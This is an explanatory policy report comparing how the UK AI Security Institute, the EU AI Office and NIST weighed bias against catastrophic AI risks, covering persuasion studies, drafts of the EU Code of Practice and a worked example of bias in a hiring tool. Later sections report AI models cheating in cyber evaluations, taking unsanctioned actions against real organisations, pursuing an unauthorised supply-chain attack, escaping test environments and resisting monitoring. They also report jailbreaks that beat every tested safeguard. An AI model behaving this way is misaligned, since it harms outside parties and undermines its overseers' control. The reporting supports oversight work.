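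The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* used the example of misinformation to explain the programme's scope, which excluded training a model to make fewer false statements but included helping people to trust genuine content even when AI output is often unreliable. Several of the other examples would be familiar to an ethics researcher, such as whether AI in the emergency services could reinforce social biases. Another research question, how insurers could better price both "ongoing harms that impact specific communities" and rare catastrophes, combined the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety.

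More than 300 groups applied. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82 and an expert panel assessed them, but the institute made the final choice of 20. It announced them in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million. The winners included:

- a study led by Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London of how workplaces can counter risks from AI
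- a project by researchers in Southampton, London and Queensland on models that can work out where somebody took a photograph, which threatens privacy
- an Alan Turing Institute project on AI-made disinformation during security incidents and the public disorder it could cause
- work at Ulster University on AI agents in judicial decisions
- a project by the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a partner on AI in high-hazard industries

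None of the 20 project titles mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. The projects on courts, healthcare and local government may well study them, since unequal treatment does serious damage there. The grants show that sociotechnical research continued after the renaming. But this was a small programme of independent studies, and it assigned no team to test leading models for bias.

### "Always focussed on"

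Peter Kyle, the science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. His department told reporters that the institute would focus on the most serious risks rather than on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change", according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. Hogarth said the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

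Kyle gave Parliament two slightly different accounts of the renaming on 24 February. In a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, he described a "change" that brought the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body (Kyle, 2025). The two accounts leave it unclear whether the institute's priorities had changed.

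The institute's published work from 2023 and 2024 supports part of Kyle's claim. Most of its results concerned cyberattack, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Its only bias results came from two demonstrations, which it declined to call robust. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* had also said that the Bletchley summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and that bias, discrimination and misinformation were better addressed in existing forums.

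Kyle accurately described where most of the institute's effort had gone, but "always" misstates what it was set up to do. That paper set the agenda for a two-day meeting, whereas the institute's own founding paper, which ministers presented to Parliament, named biased outputs and systemic discrimination as priorities for its early tests. The institute made societal impacts one of its four workstreams, hired a research director for it and designed a new bias test.

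The founding paper did not include freedom of speech among its four areas for tests, so the government was ruling out something the institute had never planned. On bias, the institute's published results already had a gap, and the announcement made that gap a policy. The institute could have repeated the career test before February 2025, but after that its researchers would have had to explain why they were doing something the minister had said was not their job.

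### Which teams took over bias?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan to address these risks. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

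Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere, and he named two programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people developing ways to reduce bias and discrimination that take account of the people and organisations involved. The department's AI assurance work aims to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. Both are relevant, but Kyle did not say in his letter or his statement that either programme would test the leading models for bias. The institute had agreements that let it examine some of those models before release, and Kyle did not say whether the other teams would have similar access.

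There is a reasonable case for putting bias work elsewhere, because much of the harm depends on how an organisation uses a system. A hospital or employer that audits its own tool may learn more than a laboratory that tests a general-purpose model. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that people use directly. When a teenager gets career advice from a chatbot, no hospital or employer is there to audit it, so the advice may go untested unless the developer tests it.

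### Seventy-seven thousand arguments about politics

The institute's largest published social study came out ten months after the renaming. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 participants. The institute collaborated with four universities on the study, which appeared in *Science*.

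Participants rated how far they agreed with one of 707 political positions, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model to argue for the position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, moral appeals or presenting a lot of evidence. They measured persuasion by comparing the participants' average opinion with that of a control group who had not had a persuasive conversation.

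Larger models persuaded people better, but further training made more difference than size. In one method, reward modelling, a second model predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be and the chatbot sends the best one. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as much larger ones. A model could therefore be among the most persuasive while falling far below the computing-power thresholds used in rules such as Biden's executive order.

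Tailoring arguments to the individual, the "microtargeting" that many people fear most, added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, and raised its effect by 27 percent compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. For example, if the simple instruction moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the instruction to use facts and evidence would move it by 12.7.

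Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggested that a model told to produce many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material. The result doesn't mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. The institute also acknowledged that the main limit on the result is that the strongest effects came from long, information-dense conversations, which people may not choose to have outside an experiment.

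A second project looked at ordinary chatbot use. The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In two randomised trials, researchers compared people who looked up political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet themselves. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, other studies have found worse effects.

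The two projects complement each other. The persuasion experiments resemble a dangerous-capability test, since the researchers told the models to change minds, and they found a real ability to persuade. Someone who read only these experiments would probably overestimate the present danger, because the voter trials, which are harm-centred, found no added harm from ordinary use. The trials don't show, however, how a campaign or a foreign government could use the same models.

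### Chatbots as company

The institute also studied people who turn to AI for emotional support. In a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the British population, 33 percent had used AI for emotional purposes or social contact in the previous year. Eight percent did so every week and 4 percent every day.

To learn how much companion chatbots matter to people, researchers studied how users of Character.AI reacted on Reddit when the service stopped working. The users' forum had about 2.5 million members and normally received about 33 posts an hour. During one outage, the rate was more than 30 times higher, and many of the posts were negative. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, which the institute compared to withdrawal symptoms.

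That evidence shows that some users are strongly attached, but not how common this is. People who post during an outage are likely to be the most upset, and complaints alone don't establish attachment, since a bank's customers would also complain if its app failed. The descriptions of anxiety and lost sleep are stronger evidence than the number of posts, though they are users' own accounts, written when they were probably upset.

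*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives better evidence of cause and effect because it reports a randomised experiment. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned participants to one version or the other, and to emotional or political conversations. People who talked to the relationship-seeking version felt better during the sessions, by 2.53 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69).

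The benefit faded over repeated sessions. Mood fell by 0.12 points per session with the relationship-seeking version, while the fall of 0.04 points with the other version was too small to distinguish from chance. At those rates, a gap of 2.53 points would close after roughly 20 to 30 sessions. The researchers found no lasting benefit to wellbeing. A single-session test would have recorded only the improvement in mood and made the relationship-seeking version look better for people than it was.

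The institute's later work on influence was more technical. In April 2026 it published a paper showing that a user's phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells users what they want to hear. In June it released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that checks whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. Both appear in *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of blog posts.

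### Fraud and child abuse become research subjects

Kyle's main addition was a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government was already making it illegal to own AI tools designed to produce such images.

The team has published less than the cyber researchers. The institute explained its approach to AI-enabled crime in July 2025 and its work on child abuse material that December. In early 2026 it published a way to measure how much text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. There are good reasons to publish little about how offenders might use AI, but doing so leaves outsiders with few results to judge.

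Fraud and sexual abuse are concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety. They already harm many people, and NIST's generative AI profile had listed abusive images alongside bias. The British government moved these harms into a security programme by treating them as crimes, which brought them more attention.

### From school puzzles to a company network

The institute's work on catastrophic risks continued to grow. The trends report, the institute's first public summary of two years of tests on more than 30 systems, describes rapid progress in almost every dangerous capability tested. Models from early 2023 succeeded in under 5 percent of attempts at 11 tasks related to self-replication. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded in more than 60 percent. The tasks are simplified, and models still struggled with the later steps, such as installing a copy of themselves on a new computer and keeping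 it running.

The report also describes a biology uplift study in which people without scientific training tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, either with a leading model or with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in probability is smaller than that figure may suggest. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the model would be about 54 percent. Writing a workable plan also doesn't show that someone could recover the virus, although the AI Security Institute reported that novices could carry out difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

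Safeguards improved unevenly. In every system it tested, the institute found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request. For biological requests, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Safeguards were weaker for other subjects, and more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer put into them.

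Models' cyber skills advanced fastest. One of the institute's practice networks had nine stages. When the trends report came out, models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages but usually failed the next two. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence.

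On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and planted no route in, so the models had to find their own. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

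The test had important limits because the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Repeating the test 12 times doesn't correct for that error, because it affected the runs in the same way. The result still shows that a model can get through a well-designed network on its own, which no model had done in the institute's tests a year earlier. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

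More capable models also made the tests harder to run safely. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which weakens construct validity because a high score may partly reflect a shortcut. It later disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). Loss of control had been the most speculative of the four areas in the founding paper, but three years later the institute was writing incident reports about it, which is the kind of evidence harm-centred researchers had asked for.

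### Which social questions survived?

| Subject | Place in the 2023 founding paper | Published before the renaming | Published after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Societal impacts | Image and career-advice tests | No results in the blog list or trends report |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Misuse and societal impacts | Demonstration of a fake online persona | Persuasion experiments, voter survey and trials |
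| Psychological effects | Societal impacts | Study of human-like AI | Emotional reliance, sycophancy |
| Privacy | Societal impacts | No dedicated test | Grants to outside researchers |
| Fraud and other crime | Misuse | Early cyber tests | Criminal misuse team, fraud tests |

Persuasion survived most easily, apparently because officials had listed it twice in the founding paper, once as something attackers could exploit and once as an effect on society. It therefore already had a security justification when the government narrowed the institute's remit to security. Kyle added another in his announcement when he promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "democratic values". Bias appeared only under societal impacts, so it lost its place when the government stopped drawing priorities from that heading.

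Security concerns don't explain all the work that continued after the renaming. The institute justified its work on emotional reliance by citing recent cases in which people had come to harm. In February 2026 it also published a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI increases workers' productivity in common tasks. The institute didn't present this study as security work, and it would be difficult to do so.

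Another explanation appears in the trends report, where the institute wrote that it studied social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and left out more diffuse economic or environmental ones. Persuasion fits this rule because larger models persuade better. Bias fits less well, since stereotypes persisted in the 2024 image test while quality improved. But the consequences of bias grow as people rely on AI for more decisions, much as those of emotional dependence do, so the institute could have included bias under this rule if ministers had not already excluded it.

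Avoiding political controversy can't be the whole reason either. For the persuasion study, the institute's researchers had to judge the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of claims about contested political issues, which is at least as sensitive as comparing career advice for rich and poor teenagers. The career test would also have been easy to repeat, because it needs only written profiles and no human participants. If the institute had run it on each of the 30 or more systems it examined, the trends report could have shown whether the gap between the advice given to rich and poor teenagers was closing.

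## How does the EU AI Office weigh fundamental rights against catastrophic risks?

Legislators wrote both fundamental rights and public safety into the AI Act, so the European Commission could not remove bias from the EU AI Office's remit with an announcement, as British ministers did at their institute. The balance between rights and safety has depended on a code of practice, which explains how companies can follow the Act, and on an amendment that changed when parts of the Act apply.

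### Which risks count as systemic?

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Under the definition reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such a risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that trains a model to the firms that build products on it.

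Fundamental rights in EU law include equal treatment, privacy and freedom of expression, so the main subjects of the harm-centred tradition count under the second condition just as weapons do. These subjects have a harder time meeting the first condition, because weak models can rank men's CVs above women's just as strong ones can, while planning a cyberattack takes an ability that weaker models lack.

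Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, lists harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy as examples of these risks, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but recitals can't override the articles. Legislators evidently expected companies to look for discrimination, but the binding text leaves room to argue that a particular bias isn't one of these risks.

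Under Article 55 of the Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), companies must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

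Nothing in this wording tells a company whether to test for weapons, bias or both. Legislators left such details to the Code of Practice.

### Discrimination in four versions of the Code

The Code is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show that they follow the Act, and those that don't sign have to show this some other way. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they worked with hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

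| Version | Date | Where discrimination and other rights risks stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination was on the list that companies had to use |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Still at least partly compulsory |
| Third draft | March 2025 | On a list for optional consideration |
| Final text | July 2025 | Companies must consider rights risks, but decide for themselves whether any are systemic |

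The first draft of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice listed risks on which companies would have had to base their risk assessments. According to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*, the list included cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

Some critics thought even this list focused too much on catastrophic risks. *EU AI Act*, a commentary by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, warned that work on the listed categories would leave too little effort for risks with more recent evidence behind them. Hugging Face also doubted that companies could handle those risks by examining a model without its context. The drafters later gave much the same reason for asking less of model companies.

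In the third draft, the drafters divided the risks into two lists. Companies always had to assess the "selected" risks, which no longer included discrimination. The other list, of risks for "potential consideration", included freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. It also included major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, so the drafters had not simply sorted the risks into ethics and safety. But the main subjects of safety research all stayed compulsory.

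The drafters also kept risk tiers compulsory for the selected risks but made them optional for all others. Risk tiers are levels of danger that a company defines in advance, along with the protections it will add at each level. A company that chose to study discrimination therefore didn't have to state how much would be unacceptable.

### Two letters to Brussels

The change angered some of the people who had negotiated the Act. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that assessing risks to rights and democracy had "suddenly" become voluntary, and that "this was never the intention". They called it dangerous and undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. Because the signatories included members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act, their account of its intent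 carries some weight, though a court would look first at the Act's wording.

A second letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), came from organisations including the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT's European office. They objected that companies would now choose which risks to examine instead of investigating what their models might do, and that outside assessors would then examine only those risks.

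Some signatories came from outside the harm-centred tradition. Two of them, The Future Society and Pour Demain, helped organise another open letter in November 2026, which urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully because of the risks from AI's dangerous cyberattack skills and loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among that letter's supporters. At least some groups concerned with catastrophic risks, then, did not see a compulsory check for discrimination as competing with their own priorities.

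### The drafters' reasons

The drafters defended the third draft in an explainer. According to the civil-society letter, they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. That is a sensible way to get companies to sign a voluntary code. But the signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to cover human rights or child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias. Companies had written the frameworks mainly for catastrophic risks, so a code modelled on them would have the same priorities.

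The drafters also argued that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. This is their best legal point, since it almost exactly matches the first condition in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The signatories answered that the Act also covers models whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones, and that wide reach can make a risk significant. Their answer is only partly convincing, because reach belongs to the second condition and a systemic risk must meet both.

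But the drafters' reading is hard to reconcile with their decision to keep harmful manipulation on the list. The British persuasion experiments, published after the Code was finished, showed that a small model can be as persuasive as much larger ones. Manipulation may therefore not qualify either if a risk has to be specific to the most capable models. A looser standard, covering problems that capable models make larger or spread further, could include discrimination as well.

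The dispute was mostly about who should do the testing. The drafters held that harms to rights arise more clearly in finished systems, so the companies that build those systems are better able to prevent them. The signatories replied that such harms also depend on how a company trains and fine-tunes the underlying model. They added that the Act requires model companies to assess systemic risks whatever duties others have.

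### A recruitment tool with a two-point bias

An example with invented figures helps test both arguments. Suppose an auditor gives a general-purpose model 1,000 pairs of CVs for an engineering job. The two CVs in each pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The model scores each CV out of 100. The CVs with men's names average 70 points and those with women's names average 68.

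Suppose three employers build recruitment tools on this model, and 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to each employer. Men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| How the employer uses the model | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews everyone who scores at least 60 | 841 | 788 |
| Interviews only those who score at least 85 | 67 | 45 |
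| Has the model copy qualifications into a table, then ranks applicants by a fixed rule | No gap from the scores | No gap from the scores |

The first employer interviews about 6 percent fewer women than men. The second interviews a third fewer with the same model bias, because a small difference in average scores matters much more near the top of the range. The third doesn't use the scores. The drafters were therefore right that nobody can work out the harm from the model alone, since the company that trained it doesn't know where an employer will set the cut-off, or whether there will be one.

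The two-point gap, however, comes from training, and the employers have few ways to remove it. They could delete names, but the model might still infer an applicant's sex from a women's football team or a period of maternity leave. Adding two points to every woman's score might break equal-treatment law. The model company can change the training and then run the same 1,000 pairs again, and the rerun costs very little.

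A shared model also spreads bias along the value chain from one company to hundreds of others, which fits the Act's third condition. When employers each have their own prejudices, a woman whom one undervalues may do better with the next, but if 300 employers all use one model, her CV may lose the same two points every time.

The example supports two separate tests. The model company can compare the pairs before release, and each employer can compare how many men and women it invites, but neither can run the other's test. The argument about downstream use therefore supports giving employers and toolmakers their own duties, but it is a weak reason to make the model company's test optional.

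Catastrophic risks also depend on how somebody uses a model, but an attacker won't carry out a safety assessment, so the model company may be the last organisation willing to check. Recruiters, by contrast, are identifiable businesses that a government can regulate. The drafters' division of labour is therefore more reasonable than the letter acknowledged, provided that the downstream rules are in force.

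### What the final Code requires

In the final text, published in July 2025, the drafters restored part of what they had removed. They kept a short list of risks that every signatory must assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

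*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how this search works. A company first lists potentially systemic risks that could come from its model, starting from broad types in an appendix. It must consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific advisers. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

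Any risk that passes this stage goes through the same process as weapons risks. The company writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds protections and starts again. The company must complete this process before it releases the model in the EU.

Whether a company has to test the biased recruitment model depends on the decision in the middle. A company could reason that older and weaker models had the same bias, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It could then stop without testing any pairs of CVs. Another company could reason that employers trust only a highly capable model to read thousands of applications, so the scale of the harm results from the model's capabilities. That company would have to run the tests. The drafters told companies to settle doubtful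 cases in good faith by going back to the Act's definition, but the definition was already in dispute.

This still improves on the third draft. A company now has to consider rights risks before it can set them aside, and it must report its process to the AI Office, whose staff can challenge a weak explanation. But a company can't skip testing for weapons risks, even if it believes its model is harmless.

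Samwald and colleagues also used a very different standard of evidence from NIST's, which had kept loss of control out of the generative AI profile. The European drafters invoked the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, told companies to consider where current trends in capability might lead, and required them to assess loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, which the civil-society letter quoted against the drafters, listed biased output among harms that were "already well established". Companies therefore had to assess a risk with less evidence behind it, but could judge for themselves whether to assess biased output. That is defensible if the possible damage is great enough, but it reverses the priority that NIST gave to existing evidence.

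The Code's safety chapter applies to models rather than finished systems, but it accounts for how a model's effects depend on its surroundings. Companies must consider, as far as they can foresee, what other software people will connect to a model. Testers need to do this when they assess the risk of cyberattacks, because a model with access to a command line can do far more than one that only answers questions. The same rule would let them test a model inside a typical recruitment tool, so the focus on models doesn't technically prevent them from studying discrimination.

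### What the Office pays others to test

To supplement companies' own assessments, the AI Office invited outside organisations in 2025 to bid for contracts worth up to €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five of which each cover one kind of risk. The amounts for those five lots come from a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*.

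| Subject | Budget | Must signatories of the Code always assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | Yes |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Yes |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | No |
| Software for evaluating AI agents | About €1.1 million (the remainder) | Not a risk category |

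The sociotechnical lot covers bias, discrimination and threats to free speech, among other subjects, so the Office is paying for research on the one group of risks left off the Code's compulsory list. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre appears to have set aside money specifically to test leading models for discrimination.

The sociotechnical lot accounts for 13 percent of the total, while cyberattack, weapons and loss of control together account for 62 percent. These shares exaggerate the difference in effort because some tests cost more than others. Comparing pairs of CVs takes a question set and some computing time, whereas a cyber test needs a practice network and a biology test needs scarce specialists. But the sociotechnical contractor must divide €1.2 million among several large subjects, and any field test with real users would quickly use up one subject's share.

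All five risk lots involve similar tasks, beginning with workshops where experts and the Office work out how each harm could occur. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons contract. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models. A comparable package for discrimination would give the Office its own figures on how biased the main models are, which no legal argument over the Code has produced.

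Such figures could also affect what companies have to do. Under the Code, a company must consider relevant information from the Office when it lists possible systemic risks. If the Office told a company that its model consistently scored women's CVs lower, the company would find it hard to leave discrimination off the list. It might still conclude that the risk wasn't systemic, but it would have to explain why to officials who had the test results.

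### What the Office has enforced so far

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office's evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

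Security breaches by AI models soon became the main subject. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

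The Commission responded with a public warning on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions, according to the European Commission's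 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine.

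Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Office can reasonably answer that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But if the lawyers are right, the Office will have little power over loss of control until a company releases the model, which may be too late.

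Officials have not publicly described any questions about discrimination. The August questions on Article 55 may have touched on it, since that article covers every systemic risk. The hacks probably came first because a break-in has a date, a victim and a company that knows what happened. Bias is harder to notice, because even when a model affects thousands of applicants, each sees only their own rejection.

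The Office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower channel and a way for firms that build on a model to report its maker. The complaint tool will probably uncover little discrimination, because a job applicant would need to know that a model had read her CV and which company had trained it. A firm that makes recruitment software is better placed to notice a pattern, but reporting it would reveal a fault in the firm's own product.

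The scientific panel may also raise rights issues. At its November meeting, it discussed the scope of its early work on all four of the Code's compulsory risks, and considered sociotechnical risks together with manipulation. The Office also consults an Advisory Forum of outside organisations. That month, the forum elected a co-chair from CDT Europe, one of the groups behind the civil-society letter, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Forum members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. The forum can't order a company to test anything, so its influence will depend on how the Office uses its advice.

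### A delay for hiring tools and a ban on nudification apps

The AI Act, as adopted, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models and the duties for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Their makers would have to test them, document how they work and let people oversee them. Harm-centred evaluation had a firmer place in this part of the Act than in any other.

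The first change happened on time, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, delayed the second. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were late. That is a fair practical reason, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

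The delay nevertheless weakened the main argument for the Code's compromise. The drafters had left discrimination largely to downstream companies because they thought those companies could handle it better. But the downstream companies have no high-risk duties under the Act until 16 months after the Commission gained its powers over models. The drafters can't be blamed, because they finished the Code before the Commission proposed the delay.

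The same amendment strengthened the law against another harm to rights. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps that undress someone in a photograph, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The civil-society letter had objected that the third draft made both subjects optional. For finished products, the ban gives its signatories more than they asked for, because a maker can't defend a banned app by arguing that the risk is small.

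Abusive images also got more attention in Britain, where the institute started work on them in the same month that ministers ruled out work on bias. Hardly anybody defends such images, and a tester needs only one to prove that an app breaks the rule. Politicians who want quick and visible protection will find them much easier to legislate against than discrimination, because discrimination shows up in averages and people disagree about which gaps between groups are unfair.

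In December 2026, the company that trained the recruitment tool's model must assess whether it could help with weapons, but can decide that the model's two-point bias isn't systemic. The firm that built the tool has another year before its duties begin. Even then, national authorities will do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority to contact.

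The AI Office and the EU's fundamental rights agency have drafted a template for the rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2027. The Office is taking comments on the draft until 15 January. A city council that wanted to use the recruitment tool would have to complete an assessment, but most private employers would not. Sex discrimination in hiring is already illegal throughout the EU, so a rejected applicant can go to court now if she has some reason to suspect that the software gave her a lower score because she is a woman.

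## Which communities did the bodies hire from?

The people who drafted the EU's Code had to choose which harms every company must assess, and American and British testers make a similar choice each time they plan a test. People tend to test for what they know, and critics have argued that governments settled the agenda by hiring people who already worried about catastrophe. The careers of those involved support this charge more strongly for Britain than for the United States, but they don't explain why the bodies' priorities changed in 2025.

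### Two teams at NIST

In 2024, NIST had two groups testing AI, and they drew on very different communities. Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA, is a linguist. She worked as a forensic scientist at the US Secret Service and spent years evaluating speech technology. At NIST she was the principal investigator for AI bias, according to IAPP's *Assessing AI's risks and impacts*.

A presentation by Amironesei and colleagues lists the disciplines of ARIA's other four leads. Jonathan Fiscus came from computer science and AI measurement, Theodore Jensen from human-computer interaction, Gabriella Waters from human-centred computing and psychology, and Razvan Amironesei from humanistic social science. The outside associates who joined them included Patrick Hall, an algorithm auditor who worked on red teaming, and Anya Jones, who worked on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits.

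Rumman Chowdhury and Kyra Yee wrote ARIA's first plan with eight others. Chowdhury had led the machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, where Yee had studied bias in how the site cropped photographs. So the team had strong ties to the harm-centred tradition, and none of its leads came from an AI safety organisation.

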